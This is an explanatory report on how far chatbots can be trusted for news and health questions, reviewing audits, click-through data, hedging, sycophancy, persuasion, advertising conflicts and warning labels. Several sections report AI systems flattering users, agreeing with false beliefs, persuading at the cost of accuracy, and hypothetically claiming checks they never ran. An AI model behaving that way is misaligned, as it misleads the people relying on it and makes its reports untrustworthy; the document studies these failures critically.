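A European news project already runs something similar on a small scale. ChatEurope (2026) describes a chatbot that answers only from articles published by its media partners, with links to them. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team had to make the model use the articles instead of its general knowledge, and replaced the fastest model, which left out details, with a slower one. They report that the approach works as long as the articles contain the answer. But many users wanted advice about their own situation, which news articles can't provide. This is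 the project's own assessment, and it would be more convincing with an error rate.

Testers can already measure some of the framework, but a good deal of it remains an aspiration:

| | What testers can measure now | What remains an aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Scores on medical and legal questions; whether claims match a supplied document | Agreed standards for each field; tests of how well agents judge one another |
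| Falsifiability | Whether a cited page supports a claim | Proof that the stated reasons produced the answer |
| Virtuous behaviour | False statements; calibration | A general tendency to look for one's own errors |
| Provenance | Whether a signature is valid | Credentials and logs that most developers use |
| Knowledge sanctuaries | Whether a system keeps to a given collection | The collections, and agreement on what belongs in them |

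Marchal and colleagues add that nobody knows how to measure the health of a whole society's knowledge, and that if AI weakens people's own reasoning, the effect may take years to show. So nobody could certify today that a system meets the whole framework, which is more useful as a list of things to test.

### How well chatbots answer questions about the news

News is a good test of competence because the facts keep changing. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the German broadcaster DW, journalists reviewed 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant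 problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, had found significant problems in more than half of the answers, so there was some improvement. The journalists knew they were reviewing AI answers, and they work for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, although developers had released many new models by then.

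A larger audit, which used a different method, appeared in May 2026. The startup Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If that is right, users who judge answers by their appearance will tend to trust the less reliable ones.

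Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so its results depend on how accurate that model is. A 90% failure rate could mean the chatbots are very bad or the grader is very strict. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that it would welcome a chance to review the data.

Other tests in 2026 were more favourable. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. This can be consistent with Forum AI's finding that chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers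 about foreign policy, because a chatbot can cite a Russian state broadcaster while rejecting its claim. A well-known falsehood is also easier to catch than a small error about an election.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closest to testing whether a system's knowledge stays current. Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A test that asked each question only once could easily miss such errors.

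These audits used different questions and standards, so nobody can combine their figures into a single error rate. They do suggest that users should check answers about recent or local matters more often than answers about settled ones.

### Whether people check

Few people seem to open the sources that AI summaries cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from a panel of 900 Americans, who opened a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to pages with a Google AI summary. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center study that found the same rate and also found that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared. The Pew study may use the same data as the first, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

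People report checking more than this. In research by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the sources, according to the British trade publication Press Gazette. iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism centre, puts the figure from the same research at 4% because it counts everyone in the survey. About 10% of people use chatbots for news, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The gap between 42% and 1% is harder to interpret. People may exaggerate how often they check, but someone who asks a chatbot about an election may also be more curious than someone who glances at a summary above search results.

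Opening the links doesn't always help either. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's five most important Quebec stories, with a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links led to an article, and only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary, so about one link in six was usable. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points out that the links a system displays are not a complete record of what it retrieved, so they fall well short of the audit trail needed for falsifiability.

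Longer explanations may not solve the problem. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which users ignored complicated explanations or relied on a system more because it gave an explanation. They suggest letting users open the evidence behind a claim when they want it. This keeps answers short but helps only the users who open the evidence.

### Hedging, flattery and persuasion

A chatbot can also signal doubt in the answer itself. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The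 wording of a hedge may therefore matter, along with how accurately it reflects the model's confidence.

Flattery can increase people's trust in a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

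Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. The researchers hadn't trained the models to agree with people, so the increase in agreement seems to have been a side effect. Neither study measured both trust and accuracy in the same conversations, but together they suggest that a company could make its chatbot more trusted and less trustworthy with a single change.

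A system's success in convincing people is also poor evidence that it is right. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A champion debater can argue for either side of a motion, so winning doesn't show that her side is true.

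Making a model more persuasive may even make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

But persuasive chatbots don't always leave people worse informed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), the British government's AI Security Institute had people research political topics with either a chatbot or ordinary internet search. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount in both groups, even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. People come away convinced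 whether a persuasive chatbot informs or misleads them, so anyone who wants to know which it did has to check its claims.

### Conflicts of interest

Suppose the patient asks what she can take for her knee instead of ibuprofen, and the chatbot suggests a branded paracetamol that costs £4. A shop's own version with the same ingredient and dose costs 50p. Everything the chatbot tells her is true, well calibrated and correctly sourced, so training that penalises failures in those properties would not penalise this answer. If the brand paid for the mention, the fault is in what the chatbot left out. The developer could train against such omissions, but it would also be receiving the brand's money.

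When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the answers said. If OpenAI keeps this promise, advertisers can't pay to have ChatGPT suggest their products in its answers. OpenAI would still have an incentive to keep people talking, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that flattery brings people back.

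*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a law against paying others to make their AI systems more favourable to the payer. It also proposes that independent testers look for bias that no single answer would reveal, by asking pairs of questions that are alike except for the developer's interests and comparing the tone and sources of the answers. For example, they could ask about two equivalent painkillers, only one of which comes from one of the developer's advertisers.

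Outsiders can influence a chatbot without paying its developer. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes research on "generative engine optimization", in which publishers edit their pages so that AI answers feature them more. A painkiller seller could use it as easily as a hospital could. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined 26,266 sources that four AI search systems cited, and an AI-text detector classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate. But a seller can now publish hundreds of independent-looking pages for very little money, which makes it cheaper to fool truth discovery methods. Developers can train a model to discount such pages, but sellers can see its answers and adapt.

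Owners and governments can also change what a chatbot tells people without retraining it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, a 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, which means officials have to decide which answers are neutral.

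Forum AI found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. A model can pick up a political slant from its training text, so this doesn't show that anyone applied pressure. To find out whether anyone did, outsiders would need to see the system prompts and a record of who changed them, which makes that record one of the more useful things a company could publish.

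### Trust lock-in

People can come to rely on a tool to judge the tool itself, which is known as trust lock-in. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 10% of its answers, and a patient opens the sources for one answer in 100. If the sources always reveal the error, she will discover one mistake in every 1,000 answers, or about one every 200 days if she asks five questions a day. If she opened the sources for half of the answers, she would find a mistake about every four days. The more she trusts the chatbot, the less she checks and the fewer mistakes she finds, so her trust grows although the chatbot hasn't improved.

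YouGov's survey *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* fits this pattern. Among people who rarely or never noticed chatbots making things up, 35% rated chatbots at least 6 out of 10 for trustworthiness, compared with 21% of those who noticed it often. Some of the first group may have asked easier questions, and others may not have checked the answers.

Lock-in tightens when people use the tool to judge its competitors. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports a Reuters Institute survey in nine countries, in which 28% of those who used AI for news had used it to evaluate a source. A chatbot that favoured its maker's products could steer these users away from the publications most likely to expose its errors. *User First Intelligence* describes a study of 11,500 searches in which Google's AI systems favoured content that Google owned. This need not be deliberate,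 since Google owns YouTube, which has a great deal of useful material. But a user who asked the same system whether its sources were fair would learn little from the answer.

Forethought's essay describes the wider problem as a feedback loop. People usually prefer the truth when they can see clearly how to get it, but those with poor methods of inquiry may be unable to recognise better ones. The essay also suggests that people may support a fair test more readily before they know that the results will contradict their views. That is a reason to agree on independent tests of chatbots now, while each political party and company can still hope to do well on them.

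Marchal and colleagues suggest a market in which people use independent ratings to choose among systems that handle evidence differently. Competition would weaken lock-in, but it wouldn't necessarily reward accuracy. If Cheng and colleagues are right, many customers would choose the chatbot that agrees with them.

### Three answers to one question

The patient now asks whether she can take paracetamol with warfarin. A designer could have the chatbot answer in any of these ways:

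| Design | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Yes, paracetamol is safe with warfarin." |
| Answer with sources | The same sentence, with a link to a health service page that explains the risk of daily use. |
| Answer that states what it could not check | "An occasional dose is usually fine, but daily use can strengthen warfarin. I don't know how often you take it or what your last blood test showed. If you take it most days, ask your clinic whether you need another test." |

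Suppose 1,000 patients ask this question, and 100 of them take paracetamol every day. The bare answer misleads all 100. With a link, the number who learn of the risk depends on how many open it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. At that rate, 25 of the 100 would find out, compared with one at the 1% rate for Google's summaries. If 80 of the 100 read the third answer carefully, 80 would find out. But the third answer will also lead some of the other 900 to phone their clinic unnecessarily. If 5% do, that is 45 calls.

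Part of this advantage comes from putting the risk in the answer, which the second design could also do. The third design adds the missing information that only the patient can supply, and it shows her what the advice depends on, so she can tell when it doesn't apply to her. It should also keep its link, since a pharmacist might want to check the page.

The chatbot's account of what it checked has to be true. An answer might include a claim that the chatbot looked for recent guidance when it ran no search. The program that runs the searches could prevent this by logging them and using the log to fill in that part of the answer.

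### Labels and warnings

European law now requires some disclosure, but not of this kind. According to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026), Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has, since 2 August 2026, required publishers to disclose when AI generated a text published to inform the public. The rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Another part of Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

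The exemption for reviewed text treats a responsible editor as a substitute for a label, which makes sense if accountability is part of what makes testimony worth believing. But the patient's conversation is private, so no editor reviews the answer, and the rule on published text probably doesn't cover it. She will learn that she is talking to an AI system, which she presumably knew, but not how reliable it is. A label can also lower people's trust in accurate and inaccurate text alike. Ofcom, the British media regulator, reports in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* that 56% of adults trust a news story less if AI wrote it.

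A common objection to requiring more warnings is that people stop reading them. Hospitals have long seen this with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those alerts were probably irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them may have been reasonable, but a doctor who gets used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

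A warning on every answer doesn't help people tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. If every answer carries the notice "AI can make mistakes", each has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is what she would have assumed without the notice. If the chatbot instead warns her about only 15 answers, 8 of them wrong, an answer with a warning has a 53% chance of being wrong and one without a warning has about a 2% chance. She then has a reason to read the warnings and to worry less about the other answers.

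The chatbot in the example flags 8 of its 10 wrong answers and only 7 of its 90 right ones. The studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed suggest that models are usually worse than this at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A designer may do better to start with warnings that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as a note that the advice varies with the dose or that the newest page the model found is six years old.
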